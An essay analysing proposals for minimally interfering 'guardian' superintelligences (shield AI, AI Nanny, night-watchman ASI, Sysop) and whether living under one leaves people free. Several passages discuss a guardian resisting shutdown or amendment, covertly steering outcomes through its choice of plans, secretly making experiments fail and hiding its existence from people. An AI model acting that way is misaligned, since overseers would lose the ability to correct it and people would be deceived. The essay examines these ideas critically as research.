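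A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one option out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. After 100 such choices, the guardian has supplied 1,000 bits and selected one sequence out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. The interference score is the same whichever sequence the guardian selects.

The guardian may still not have steered anything, since ten bits might settle only the shapes of some clouds. Steering takes foresight and a preference. Suppose the guardian can predict how each option will affect people's trust in it, that these effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that a design flaw makes it prefer to be trusted. The best of 1,024 options will on average raise trust by about 3.2 standard deviations. If the effects add up, 100 such choices will raise it by about 320 standard deviations, while 100 random choices would usually leave it within 20 of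 where it started. A tiny preference is enough, because nothing in the score counts against it.

Exact ties between plans' scores may be rare, but the make-up of the next century would then depend on tiny differences between rough estimates.

The natural remedy is for the guardian to choose at random. Its preferences then can't affect which of the 1,024 options wins, and a hundred draws don't push the world in any direction. The lottery has to use something the guardian can't predict, such as radioactive decay. The list of options also has to be fair, because the guardian could otherwise split one favourite plan into 900 versions that differ only by a millisecond and give it 900 tickets. To prevent this, the designer would need a rule for when two plans count as one, and such a rule depends on which differences matter.

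A lottery is also somewhat perverse when the guardian knows what each option leads to. Suppose 10 of the 1,024 options would lead to a war that kills a million people, too few deaths to breach a threshold set for the whole species. In 100 such lotteries, the chance of starting at least one of these wars is about 63%. The guardian could remove those 10 options before each draw, and almost anyone would want it to, but it would then be ranking worlds by how well people's lives go. It would also need a reason not to remove the options that lead to a famine, or to a particularly unhappy decade.

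A designer might prevent this by having the guardian choose a plan by lot before making any detailed forecast. It would check that each plan keeps humanity safe enough and deliberately learn nothing else. This is probably the best version of the remedy, since it limits the foresight in the first step of the argument. It works less well for a guardian responsible for the next thousand years, which must forecast wars and politics to judge the risk of extinction. A fixed public rule, such as using the plan that needs the least fuel, would also prevent favouritism and be easier for people to check than a lottery, but it could lead to a war just as easily.

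### Clear cases, short rankings and intentions

Defenders of a guardian can say that a boundary can be real even if it is vague. Noon is clearly day, even though nobody can name the minute when day becomes night. Similarly, deflecting a comet is clearly protection, and rewriting a novelist's brain to cheer him up is clearly not. The lack of a sharp line therefore doesn't make restraint and improvement the same thing. A machine still needs a verdict in unclear cases, but the designer can give it a default, such as standing back. Ageing is a different kind of problem, because most of the principles above clearly put it on the side that the designer didn't want.

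Another reply is that the rule does involve values, but far fewer than a full account of the good. This seems right, and it is the main weakness of the sixth step. Marking each of 1,024 possible worlds as acceptable or unacceptable takes 1,024 bits, while ranking them all from best to worst takes about 8,800, and the ratio grows with the number of worlds. The acceptable worlds may also be picked out by a simple description, such as "humanity survives". But the guardian needs more than this, because its impact measure also has to specify which changes matter. A coarser ranking also produces more ties, so the less the designer tells the guardian about values, the more futures it has to choose among without guidance.

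The most useful reply concerns intention. In a companion paper with the same main title, Quinn defends a version of the doctrine of double effect, on which harm that comes from deliberately using people is harder to justify than harm that an agent merely foresees, because deliberate use treats the victims as available for the agent's purposes. Two guardians could leave a country equally poor for different reasons. One stands back because poverty doesn't threaten the species. The other wants poor countries to stay poor because it has worked out that they build fewer dangerous laboratories, so only this second guardian is using the people's poverty.

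Quinn's discussion of a train suggests how to tell such guardians apart. You are on a train, going to save some drowning people, when you see someone tied to the track. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to reach the others. Quinn thinks you kill the person on the track, since you are using the train's motion for your own purpose. If you had some other reason for not stopping the train, and wouldn't have minded if another passenger had stopped it, you would only have let the person die.

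We can also ask whether a guardian would mind if people prevented the harm themselves. Two guardians might ignore ageing for fifty years before researchers find a cure. A guardian that was only standing back would let the cure spread, but one that preferred a world in which people grow old would make the experiments fail. Both rules rank possible worlds, and both guardians behaved the same way until the discovery, but only the first lets the outcome depend on what people do rather than on what the guardian wants.

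This is a real difference between restraint and choosing a world, even without a sharp line between comets and ageing. Either guardian could still have stopped the cure, so the objection to domination remains. The difference may also be hard to observe, because a superintelligence can make an experiment fail without leaving evidence. Even a restrained guardian would sometimes block the cure. If the same technique made it easy to engineer a virus that could kill everyone, both guardians might make the experiments fail, and only someone who could inspect their reasoning would know which of them wanted people to go on ageing.

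## What a guardian must do in order to stand back

Before a guardian can decide whether to stop an experiment, it has to know about the experiment and be able to stop it. The most detailed designs are largely lists of such powers and when to use them. They are almost the opposite of the Unobtrusive Guardian, because they are based on the expectation that the worst dangers will come from people with new technology, so most of the machine's job is to interfere with people.

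### Three designs and the Sysop

The shield AI, proposed in 2010, was a stopgap. Its proposer expected an AI that could act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition to take a long time to build, and wanted something to stop anyone from launching a dangerous AI in the meantime. The shield AI would follow a "homeostatic function", aiming to keep the world roughly as it is now rather than maximising a utility function. It would hunt down AIs that were growing too powerful too quickly, and could never seize more than a set amount of each of several thousand kinds of resources.

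The proposer guessed that this might take 6 person-years instead of 400. The machine would only have to monitor a few thousand AI researchers, using three good satellites and some hacking, and occasionally cut off a laboratory's electricity. It would stop once the chance of a dangerous launch fell to about 0.1% a year or it had used up one of its quotas. A critic replied that "stop" is surprisingly hard to define for an AI that influences the world just by existing. An AI that values the world as it is now also uses the starting state as its baseline, which led an agent in the gridworld experiments to block ordinary changes.

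In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes an "AI Nanny" about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a huge number of robots. It would delay the Singularity, the point at which AIs far more intelligent than people begin to transform the world, until people know how to make it go well. The AI Nanny would be strongly inhibited from rapidly raising its own intelligence, and would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel's later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that prevents the Singularity forever.

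The AI Nanny is hardly a least-interference design, because Goertzel also wants it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Its most general restraint is a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. This rules out unpopular interference but doesn't limit how much the machine can interfere when people approve. To apply the restraint, the machine has to predict how billions of people would judge plans they have never heard of.

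The night watchman is closer to a guardian. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that would keep the peace between countries. It is named after Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, a government that protects people from violence and theft, stops armed groups from threatening its ability to do so, and does nothing else. The proposal assumes that the US and China are racing to build a superintelligence and that researchers have basically learned how to build AIs they can trust. The night watchman could then be the centrepiece of a treaty that ends the race. The proposal's author later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea in 2022.

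| | Shield AI | AI Nanny | Night watchman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts against | AIs that grow too powerful too quickly | Dangerous technology, disease, scarcity | Invasions, mass attacks, rival superintelligences, lock-in |
| Main limit | Quotas on resources | Slow self-improvement | An agreed list of duties |
| Retires | When people can build a friendly AI | Within 200 years | When the major powers agree |

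The "Sysop" in Yudkowsky's (2001) *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* looks like a fourth design. It would be a single AI acting as an operating system for the whole Solar System. People could do what they liked with the matter they controlled. They might notice the Sysop only if they tried to turn some of that matter into a laser aimed at someone else's house, and got an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky remarked that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness", and hoped that the Sysop's presence on Earth would be utterly unobtrusive.

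The Sysop resembles a guardian in its powers and behavior. But Yudkowsky thought that programmers should first build a friendly AI with a good grasp of human morality, which would then work out whether the world needed a Sysop. A guardian is attractive because it requires less knowledge, and this plan gives up that advantage. The Sysop would also protect much more than survival. One of Yudkowsky's reasons for it is the danger of a "hell polis", a sealed society whose rulers torture trillions of minds. A guardian that only kept those minds alive would have no reason to stop the torture.

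The other designs may not require much less knowledge either. *Nanny AI*, a wiki page, reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's view that programming a safe AI Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of friendly AI. Goertzel disagrees because he thinks the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals intact while it makes itself massively more intelligent, which the AI Nanny wouldn't do. His argument doesn't apply to the night watchman, which would make itself massively more intelligent. One commenter on the night watchman proposal suggested that anyone able to build one might do better to build an AI that maximises human flourishing.

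### Wars, viruses and surveillance

The night watchman's main duty is to prevent invasions and large catastrophes, such as a genocide or the release of a deadly virus. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the attack couldn't succeed. If Russia went ahead anyway, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

Humanity has survived invasions throughout its history, so a guardian doesn't need to stop most of them to keep the species alive, though it may need to stop a war between nuclear powers. The duty to stop other invasions comes from valuing peace and national borders, and it also gives countries a reason to sign the treaty.

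The proposal's author would reluctantly allow an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan if China would not join without it. A designer concerned only with extinction probably would not choose that exception, because the invasion could bring two nuclear powers into conflict. The night watchman would have to allow the invasion while stopping the war from spreading.

A guardian of the species' survival must clearly stop an engineered virus that could kill everyone. It should also leave single murders to the police, though this departs from Nozick, whose minimal state protects individuals. But the distinction between large and small violence doesn't settle every case. One commenter asked what the night watchman would do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a persecuted ethnic group tried to secede. The ban on genocide would give the machine a reason to protect the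 group, but it would still have to decide whether that included letting them secede.

All these duties require surveillance, which has no value in itself in any of the designs. The night-watchman proposal includes as little of it as possible. According to the proposal, armies should be easy to spot and bioterrorists somewhat harder. One commenter suggested inspectors who look only for self-replicating weapons. Human inspectors can't forget whatever else they see, but an AI inspector's memory could be wiped, leaving only its official report. Another commenter replied that people wouldn't trust the promise to search for nothing else, and that even honest inspectors would set a tempting precedent.

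Laboratories could also agree to inspect each other. That might reassure the honest ones, but a commenter pointed out that it doesn't help much if the weapon is cheap and easy to make. Wiping memories limits what people can do with the information, but it doesn't reduce how much they are watched.

### Blocking rivals

A designer can use a comet's mass and speed to calculate how much power a guardian needs to deflect it, but can't make the same calculation for a rival superintelligence, because a rival can improve. If a rival became stronger than the guardian, it could disable the guardian, and every danger the guardian was holding back would return. Blocking rivals is therefore necessary for survival, even if a particular rival has no wish to harm anyone.

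Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a world that lets everyone launch a superintelligence won't last. Most of them might be good, but anyone who keeps turning over cards will eventually find the ace of spades. If each new superintelligence had an independent 1-in-52 chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor would pass 50% at the 36th launch. His argument assumes that a single aggressor can ruin things for everyone who lacks impregnable defences. Later launches would be much less dangerous if the earlier superintelligences could protect everyone else.

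The night watchman would either prevent the training of rival superintelligences or audit them to make sure they wouldn't do anything it would have to stop. Auditing interferes less, since a country could keep an AI that passed. But the audit might involve watching the whole training process, and governments could see that as giving up their most valuable secrets.

A guardian must be able to find and defeat the strongest AI that anyone could build in secret, so the power it needs depends on what everybody else can do, however modest its own purpose is. It must also watch more places as training a dangerous AI takes less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a project that needs an enormous data centre today would need only about a thousandth of that computing power in ten years, and many more buildings could house it.

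The shield AI's quotas don't solve this problem. If the quotas never change, a rival that gathers twice as much computing power may be able to beat the shield AI. If they rise with the rival's resources, they no longer limit the shield AI much. A critic in the 2010 discussion added that rules about how the machine may treat people would be obstacles to its main goal, so it would tend to find ways round them.

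A guardian that must stay ahead of other AIs can either improve itself or hold them back. Suppose it is secure only while it is at least ten times as capable as any other AI, on some imaginary scale. If its score is fixed at 100, it must keep every other AI at 10 or below, but if it improves to 1,000, it can let them reach 100.

The AI Nanny is close to the fixed case because it isn't allowed to improve quickly. Goertzel therefore tells it to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its goals. That could include much besides AI, such as encryption it couldn't break. When asked how the Nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel compares it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison is convincing for people working alone, but less so for people using AIs nearly as capable as the Nanny.

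The night watchman has a duty to improve itself, so that it can safely allow better AIs. The duty comes mainly from wanting technology to advance and from the need to win over countries that want powerful AIs of their own. Survival also requires it if secret projects keep improving, but not if a freeze on AI would hold. One suggestion is that the night watchman could earn the resources it needs by taking part ethically in the world economy. But an AI more capable than any company might end up owning a large share of that economy, which would conflict with its aim of leaving the world alone.

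To survive, the guardian must also resist shutdown, since anyone planning an attack would want to switch it off first. The night watchman must therefore reject any attempt to shut it down or change its aims except through procedures agreed before its launch. This also protects mistakes from correction. Goertzel says only "Oops" about the possibility that somebody sees a fatal flaw in the AI Nanny shortly after it starts, when nobody can undo it.

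### Space, lock-in and extortion

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* gives the night watchman several other duties that have little to do with keeping people alive, such as stopping countries from claiming large parts of space too early. In the paper's example, England in 1700 gives the other major powers all its parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. We wouldn't accept that treaty today, because those powers couldn't speak for people not yet born and had no idea how much they were giving away. If Singapore now bought a similar claim and sent out probes to settle it, the night watchman would stop the probes.

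A guardian of the species might prefer to let the probes go, since people living around many stars would be harder to wipe out. It would have reason to inspect the probes in case they built a rival out of its reach, but no reason to care who owned the stars. Concern about ownership comes from a further aim, fairness to later generations.

One commenter thought this duty was unnecessary because people would ignore an absurd claim. Spain and Portugal once signed a treaty dividing the world outside Europe between them, and nearly everyone else ignored it. But other countries could do so because they had ships. They might find it harder to ignore a claimant that had already settled the territory and could defend it.

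The night watchman must also prevent other kinds of lock-in, particularly authoritarian governments that use AI to make themselves permanent. The purpose of this duty is to let people change their minds later, not to keep them alive, which a dictatorship can do. It could be the most intrusive duty on the list, because the machine would have to judge when a party that keeps winning elections has become impossible to remove, and it might have to overrule a government that had never attacked another country.

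*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, lists AI-enabled autocracies and races to seize resources in space among the "grand challenges" that rapid technological progress could bring. This supports the worry behind both duties, but the paper also argues that people can't always delegate such challenges to future AI systems. That is a problem for a design meant to postpone the hardest decisions until people have better AI advisers.

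The last duty is to prevent extortion and other underhanded bargaining. In the author's example, the US tells Muslim countries to sign a deal or it will draw a lot of pictures of Muhammad. Nobody's life depends on this duty. A commenter objected that most negotiation is underhanded in some sense, because each side uses whatever leverage it has. To distinguish a threat from a tough offer, the night watchman would have to know what each side was entitled to do if the talks failed, and someone would have to choose that baseline too.

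A designer could remove these duties and still have a guardian of the species. The machine would then intervene less often and need to know less about justice, but it would need almost as much power, because blocking rivals would take as much as before.

### The case for the night watchman

The author argues that some version of the design could win broad support, keep the peace and lock in very little. Broad support would require the major powers to agree on a document setting out the machine's duties. They would then need to be able to verify that the machine's builders had trained it on that document and hadn't hidden a way to control it. The author thinks it is reasonable to hope for a process about half as trustworthy as this ideal.

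The model for the founding document is the US Constitution. The states disagreed about the slave trade and about how many representatives each should have, but they all wanted a union and reached a compromise. Today's powers would have AIs to help them reach one. The example shows that such bargaining can succeed, but the compromise on the slave trade was not acceptable to the people being traded. Taiwan could be in a similar position if the other powers conceded it to get China to sign.

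The claim about peace is that war would be pointless because the night watchman would be by far the most capable AI and would make sure it stayed so. This seems right if the machine works as intended.

The claim about lock-in depends on the night watchman having a small role. The watchman wouldn't decide how to divide the universe, and later generations could settle such questions when they were wiser and safer. Countries might form a world government, much as the American states formed a union, and the night watchman would allow it as long as nobody used coercion. The philosopher Will MacAskill has a similar hope, which Wiblin summarises under the name "viatopia". On this view, nobody yet knows what an ideal future looks like, so society should first reach a good way station from which it can steer itself.

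People would still disagree about what the founding document meant. The author suggests that a panel of humans, AIs or AI-assisted humans could settle these disputes, as courts do. The night watchman could also predict what such a panel would agree on, or what the world's powers would accept in a fair bargain weighted by their power. Predicting a panel's verdict takes detailed knowledge of how people think about right and wrong, though the designer wouldn't have to write that knowledge down. Weighting the bargain by power would favour whoever was strong at the time.

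Amending the duties or retiring the machine would require a consensus of the major powers. The author wants this to be difficult, but doesn't want the rule to name the US and China, since neither may matter much in a century. An old treaty that still gave great power to the Vatican would look just as out of place today. But a rule without names still needs a test for which countries are major powers, and military strength, an obvious test, would mean little in a world where nobody can fight.

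Consensus also gives every major power a veto. If there were five and each independently had an 80% chance of agreeing to retire the night watchman, the chance that all would agree would be only 33%. A power that benefited from the arrangement could keep it going indefinitely.

The AI Nanny's 200-year term ends without a vote, but if people learned how to build a friendly superintelligence after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. Goertzel doesn't mind, since people would be living well in the meantime. If the hard problems were still unsolved after 200 years, people could launch the Nanny again. The shield AI has no reliable exit. Its proposer hoped that people with a provably friendly AI could gather enough resources to overpower the shield, but admitted that this might be impossible if the shield was already close to the physical limits of computing.

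### Who watches it, and what people can still decide

Commenters on the night watchman proposal asked, "who night-watches the night-watchman?" The best answer in the proposal is to divide the work among several AIs. One could decide what to do, another could check that the decision was within the agreed duties, and a third could carry it out. This protects against a fault in one of them, though AIs that the same people trained in the same way might share a fault. One commenter thought that any AI trained to be a good night watchman would pick up other values, so nobody could trust it to be politically neutral without some such division.

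The US and China could also each build a night watchman. The Chinese one might oversee the US and its allies, and the American one the rest of the world. But if the American machine tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan, the Chinese machine might try to stop the American one. The author doesn't resolve that dispute, which could become the kind of conflict the design is meant to prevent.

Another commenter feared that a single machine with a monopoly on violence would be very close to global authoritarianism. That commenter preferred many night watchmen with separate territories, so that people could move to one they liked, and liked that some would let AIs develop freely. Separate watchmen would work well enough for most of the duties, but not for blocking rivals, because a dangerous AI built in the most permissive territory would threaten all the others.

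Bargaining would also change. Countries now judge any deal partly by how they would do in a war, because war is the last resort. A commenter pointed out that if the night watchman rules out war, much depends on what happens instead when talks fail. On Earth, each country could keep what it already owns, but that doesn't work in space, where nothing has an owner yet.

Suppose two countries are dividing the asteroids. One has 80% of the rockets and 20% of the people, and the other has the reverse. If failed talks mean that whoever arrives first keeps what it finds, the country with more rockets can expect about 80% without a deal, so it won't accept much less. If failed talks mean a division by population, that country can expect only 20%. If nobody may take anything until both agree, the country that can wait longer has the advantage. Whoever writes the rule for failed talks therefore largely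 decides the outcome, and the powers would probably want to know the rule before signing. So some of the questions the night watchman was going to leave for later would have to be settled first.

Human influence could also fade without anyone breaking the peace. If AIs did nearly all the work, governments and companies would depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. The commenter who raised this thought that enforced peace might make the problem easier to solve, because states would face less pressure to compete economically. But a guardian charged only with human survival would have no reason to act while everyone stayed alive. Even the duty to prevent lock-in would be hard to apply, since there may be no particular day when people lose control.

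The same commenter worried that the US or China might tell a superintelligence to disrupt the other country's culture with propaganda, which could do enormous damage without any weapons. The night watchman could stop such a campaign, but it would have to distinguish illegitimate influence from ordinary persuasion, and a slightly wrong rule might set the limits of public debate for a very long time.

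Several commenters doubted that states would agree to any of this. One thought that no major nation would give up invasion as a last resort. This commenter also argued that the machine shouldn't be settling international conflicts as well if extinction is a real danger, and that people should ask for something much more ambitious if it isn't. Another noted that countries can already make very strong commitments, such as promising nuclear retaliation against anyone who breaks a rule, and that powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges. A trustworthy machine might make promises easier to enforce, but it wouldn't make states want to promise more.

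A narrower treaty would require less of its signatories. One commenter would limit the machine to blocking other powerful self-improving AIs and self-replicating weapons, such as engineered viruses, because general peacekeeping is much more contentious. A single country with a temporary lead might launch such a guardian without asking anyone. If a coalition built it, the guardian would have to watch the founding members constantly, since each would be tempted to secretly seek overwhelming power. The commenter didn't expect that arrangement to be stable for long, but thought it could be a step towards something better.

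## Freedom under a guardian that rarely acts

Suppose the major powers agree on a guardian, it works as intended, and in three hundred years its only visible act is to deflect a comet. People marry, vote and quarrel much as they would have without it. Whether they are free depends on whether freedom requires only that nobody interferes with them or also that nobody has the power to interfere.

### Interference and domination

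On the first view, which philosophers call negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. This guardian hardly ever stops anyone, so it takes away almost no freedom.

The second view goes back to the Roman republic, where a slave with an easy-going master was still a slave. Philip Pettit, its best-known modern defender, says in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates people if it can interfere with them more or less at will, even if it never does. An employer who could fire staff for their politics dominates them even if he lets them say what they like, because they speak only with his permission.

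Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, the choices people need in order to flourish in their society, such as moving house or managing their own affairs. Releasing a plague isn't one of them, so a device that could only stop plagues would dominate nobody. But a guardian that can find every secret laboratory and defeat every rival AI could also stop people from moving house, however narrow its instructions are.

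*Non-domination and pure negative liberty*, a 2012 article, discusses an objection from the philosophers Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, who ask whether negative liberty explains the harm of having a master just as well as non-domination does. For example, an employee who may be fired for speaking out is less free to both speak out and keep the job, and the loss of freedom grows with the risk. On this account, a master who almost certainly won't interfere takes away very little freedom. Pettit thinks the likelihood of interference is one reason to worry and the power to interfere is another, however unlikely its use. Most human masters give people both reasons. A guardian that acts once in three centuries gives them almost only the second, so the two theories disagree sharply about it.

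### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree however kindly it behaved. His starting point is a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if we're lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. In outline, the argument is:

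1. We should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us.
2. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
3. Even a friendly superintelligence could do this.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

"Arbitrarily" here means without being forced to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected. An AI that asked everyone what they wanted before it acted could still act arbitrarily, because it could ignore the answers. Sparrow says power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that the powerful must justify what they do and people can stop them if the justification fails. People couldn't overthrow a superintelligence the way citizens can ultimately overthrow a government.

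Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference. He expects people to fail it with a superintelligence. He thinks they would try to please it, as dogs please their owners, and would struggle to make plans while worrying about its reaction. This part of the argument is weaker against a guardian that rarely acts. If it grants no favours and ignores everything except threats to the species, people gain nothing by flattering it. But they still couldn't stop it if it started to act in other ways.

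### Can a guardian interfere at will?

The third step is open to question because a guardian would have to follow its goals. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes an early definition by Pettit, under which a dominating agent can interfere "with impunity and at will". A guardian would have impunity, since nobody could punish it. But if its goal is to interfere as little as possible, it would not want to stop people from moving house, and it would resist any change that would make it want to, just as Gandhi would refuse the pill.

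Sparrow answers that such a machine could still eat us if it wanted to, so we would be subject to its whims. This would be true of any sufficiently powerful machine, whatever its goals. Yet he also says that human freedom requires an AI that could not act against our interests, presumably because its design made it unable ever to want to. By that standard, its goals do matter. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and he warns that they would make any mistake about our interests permanent. He also isn't sure that something with such limits would be an agent.

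In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) replies to the last doubt by noting that most of us cannot want to torture a child for fun, yet we are still agents. We might not be agents if many more desires were impossible for us, but Luck points out that people who believe in a perfectly good God usually regard God as an agent too.

Ordinary law also suggests that unwillingness can protect freedom. A law against mugging works largely by making the mugger afraid of prison, though he remains as strong as before. If his fear can free pedestrians from his power, a far more reliable unwillingness in the guardian could presumably free people from its power too. One difference is that citizens control the police and courts that keep the mugger afraid. Luck quotes a definition under which power is arbitrary unless effective rules reliably constrain it and give the people subject to it control over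 its use. The guardian's goal might be a very reliable constraint, but people would control the guardian only through whatever amendment procedure its builders provided.

The goal also leaves room for discretion, since many plans may tie for the lowest interference score. Pettit describes a team of beach lifeguards who have a ready plan for each of a few emergencies, such as a swimmer with cramp in deep water. They would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A guardian with a fixed list of emergencies and responses would be like well-regulated lifeguards, and it would be misleading to say it could interfere at will. But one reason to use a superintelligence is that nobody can list all the threats in advance. A guardian that judges for itself what is dangerous and invents the response has much more discretion.

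People usually deal with an institution that is too powerful by reforming it, for example by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this works only while people remain capable enough to monitor the institution, contest its decisions and override them. When the difference in ability is itself the source of domination, there is nothing for reform to correct, and it isn't clear what it would mean to contest the decisions of an agent that far outperforms its critics. So Sparrow's third step is probably true of a guardian flexible enough to deal with unfamiliar threats, though it may be false of one with a short, exact list of duties.

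### Whether some domination is acceptable

Luck doesn't dispute that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us. He replies that Sparrow's argument proves too much, because it applies equally to God. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist, and Luck expects many people to reject that conclusion.

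Some people would accept it. Another difference from the case of God is that people decide whether to build a guardian, and its builders have to answer for choosing to put everyone under its power.

Luck's own solution is to reject the first step of the argument. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. The attack goes ahead if the AI can't act against human interests, but an AI that can do so stops it. The future in which the AI intervenes is better, although the AI dominates people. Luck concludes that we should want to be as free as possible without ruling out interference for the right reasons. He compares this with the philosopher Anca Gheaus's view that children should be dominated as little as possible, but that removing all of their parents' power over them would deprive them of adequate care and intimacy.

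This is a better defence of a wise AI than of a guardian. A guardian of the human species would let the attack go ahead unless it put humanity at risk, because it doesn't protect aliens. To interfere for the right reasons, it would need to know what they are, and its designer hoped to do without that knowledge. Luck himself isn't particularly confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

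A simpler defence is that extinct people have no freedom to lose. Sparrow doesn't deny that we might sometimes have good reason to become an AI's pets, but thinks we should regard the prospect as a threat, not a promise. The strength of that reason depends on how likely extinction is without a guardian and whether people could prevent it another way.

### A guardian like gravity

A more hopeful view is that people could live under a guardian much as they live under the laws of physics. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong essay, points out that physics governs people in the smallest detail without coercing their wills. It argues that a superintelligence could similarly arrange the world without taking over the decisions of weaker minds, because avoiding coercion could be one of its aims.

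According to the essay, this would not leave people with everything they want. AIs may keep humanity alive and comfortable on a tiny share of the universe's matter. A given amount of matter can support only so much thinking, so nobody living on that share could grow to match the strongest AIs. A guardian that has to stay ahead of every rival would impose a similar limit. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Ariel Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, including one with a "gatekeeper" that interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence. In that future, technological progress is stuck forever.

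The comparison with physics is good in one respect. Gravity treats everyone alike, and people can learn how it works and build aeroplanes. But gravity has no aims, so it doesn't respond when people find a way round it. A guardian would close the gap if it learned that a group had found a way to build a superintelligence undetected.

Unlike the strength of gravity, the guardian's design was chosen. Its builders could have given it a different threshold, had it leave some technology alone, or not built it, so people can reasonably ask them to justify those choices. This fits Pettit's theory, in which nature can deprive people of what they need but only an agent can dominate them. A guardian therefore can't escape the charge of domination merely by acting as regularly as a law of nature.

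### Help that makes a life worse

Yudkowsky's essay *Free to Optimize* discusses a different loss, which can occur even if nobody minds having a master. It describes two ways a powerful helper can make a life worse. The help may be so thorough that people's choices no longer affect how things turn out, or people may rely on it so much that they stop using their own strength.

The essay's example about money shows the first danger most clearly. An AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000 and predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. The gift is only 0.025% of the total, but if you had done no work, the AI would have given you the whole million, so you would have had a million dollars whatever you did. If the AI instead gave you $1,000,000 outright and left you to earn the same $999,750, it would help you far more, but every dollar you earned would make you a dollar richer.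 The essay concludes that this second AI constrains your life less.

A guardian with a survival threshold works like the AI that gave $250, because it adds only as much safety as people fail to provide for themselves. Suppose that over a century asteroids pose a 3% risk of extinction and viruses a 5% risk, and that people could cut the virus risk to 1% with effort. Adding risks this small gives roughly the right total.

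| Risk of extinction | People make no effort | People make the effort |
|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 8% | 4% |
| Guardian that allows a total risk of 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Guardian that stops only asteroids | 5% | 1% |

With the threshold guardian, people's effort doesn't change the risk, though it does reduce how much the guardian has to interfere. With the asteroid guardian, whether people make an effort matters a great deal, so leaving their survival up to them means accepting a higher chance that they will die out.

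That may not be worth it. *Free to Optimize* says that if the aim is to cure cancer, it doesn't matter who finds the cure, and most people would probably feel the same about stopping an asteroid. They care much more about shaping their own careers and friendships, which a guardian of the species has no reason to guarantee. The first danger is therefore fairly small under this kind of guardian. It would be much greater under one that kept every individual alive, because people's own caution would no longer affect whether they survived.

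The essay's remedy for both dangers is a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for people to plan around. Its model is legal precedent, which Yudkowsky once thought was mere respect for the past, until he learned that it lets people sign contracts and make plans knowing how the law will apply. People would pray to a god who handed out favours, but they would treat fixed rules as they treat gravity, which nobody prays to when an aeroplane is in danger. *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky's summary of related ideas, adds that the rules should be the same for everyone, and that the benefit should come from choosing them well at the start rather than from steering individual lives.

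One commenter on *Free to Optimize* objected that the rules we want are about complicated things like people and harm, so applying them might take intelligence, and we could end up living under an alien mind after all. A reply said that judges also reason in complicated ways, but people can predict them because judges' minds work like their own. This is much less reassuring about a guardian, whose mind may not work like ours.

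Predictable rules also conflict with least interference. In each case, the guardian picks the plan with the lowest impact score. It might spoil one laboratory's samples, delay another's funding and leave a third alone. A published rule against growing certain viruses outside ten named laboratories would stop more people, including many who would never have caused a leak, but everyone could plan around it. That rule seems better for freedom, though it would score worse on most impact measures.

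### Hidden and known guardians

People can plan around a guardian only if they know it exists. One of the futures Conn summarises has a "protector god", an AI that maximises human happiness but intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and hides so well that many people doubt it exists. A guardian aims at survival rather than happiness, but it could hide in the same way, and several of the baselines and impact measures would reward it for hiding.

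Secrecy seems to solve some of the problems above. People can't flatter a guardian they don't know about, or relax because they trust it to save them. Secrecy might also satisfy the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the main evil is ranking as someone's inferior rather than being in their power. As Pettit describes this view, people become someone's inferiors only if they register that person's greater power, so an undetected guardian couldn't make them its inferiors. Kolodny also applies the idea only to relations between human beings, so it may not cover a machine.

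On Pettit's theory, secrecy makes matters worse. Someone can live under another's power without knowing it, and may discover only later that they were less free than they thought. Deceiving people about their options is also a form of interference. Suppose voters cut the budget for asteroid defence, believing they are accepting a risk of extinction that a guardian has already removed. They are mistaken about what they are choosing. A hidden guardian that actively maintained such mistakes would therefore interfere with people constantly, even in centuries when it had no threat to stop.

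*Free to Optimize* reaches a similar conclusion by considering what people want. It discusses an AI that pretends it won't help and then helps when things go badly, and notes that this approach didn't work very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, two heads of the US central bank. A superintelligence might deceive people more successfully, but the protector god still gives them only the belief that they steer their own lives. People can want to actually steer them, just as someone can want a real lover rather than a convincing puppet.

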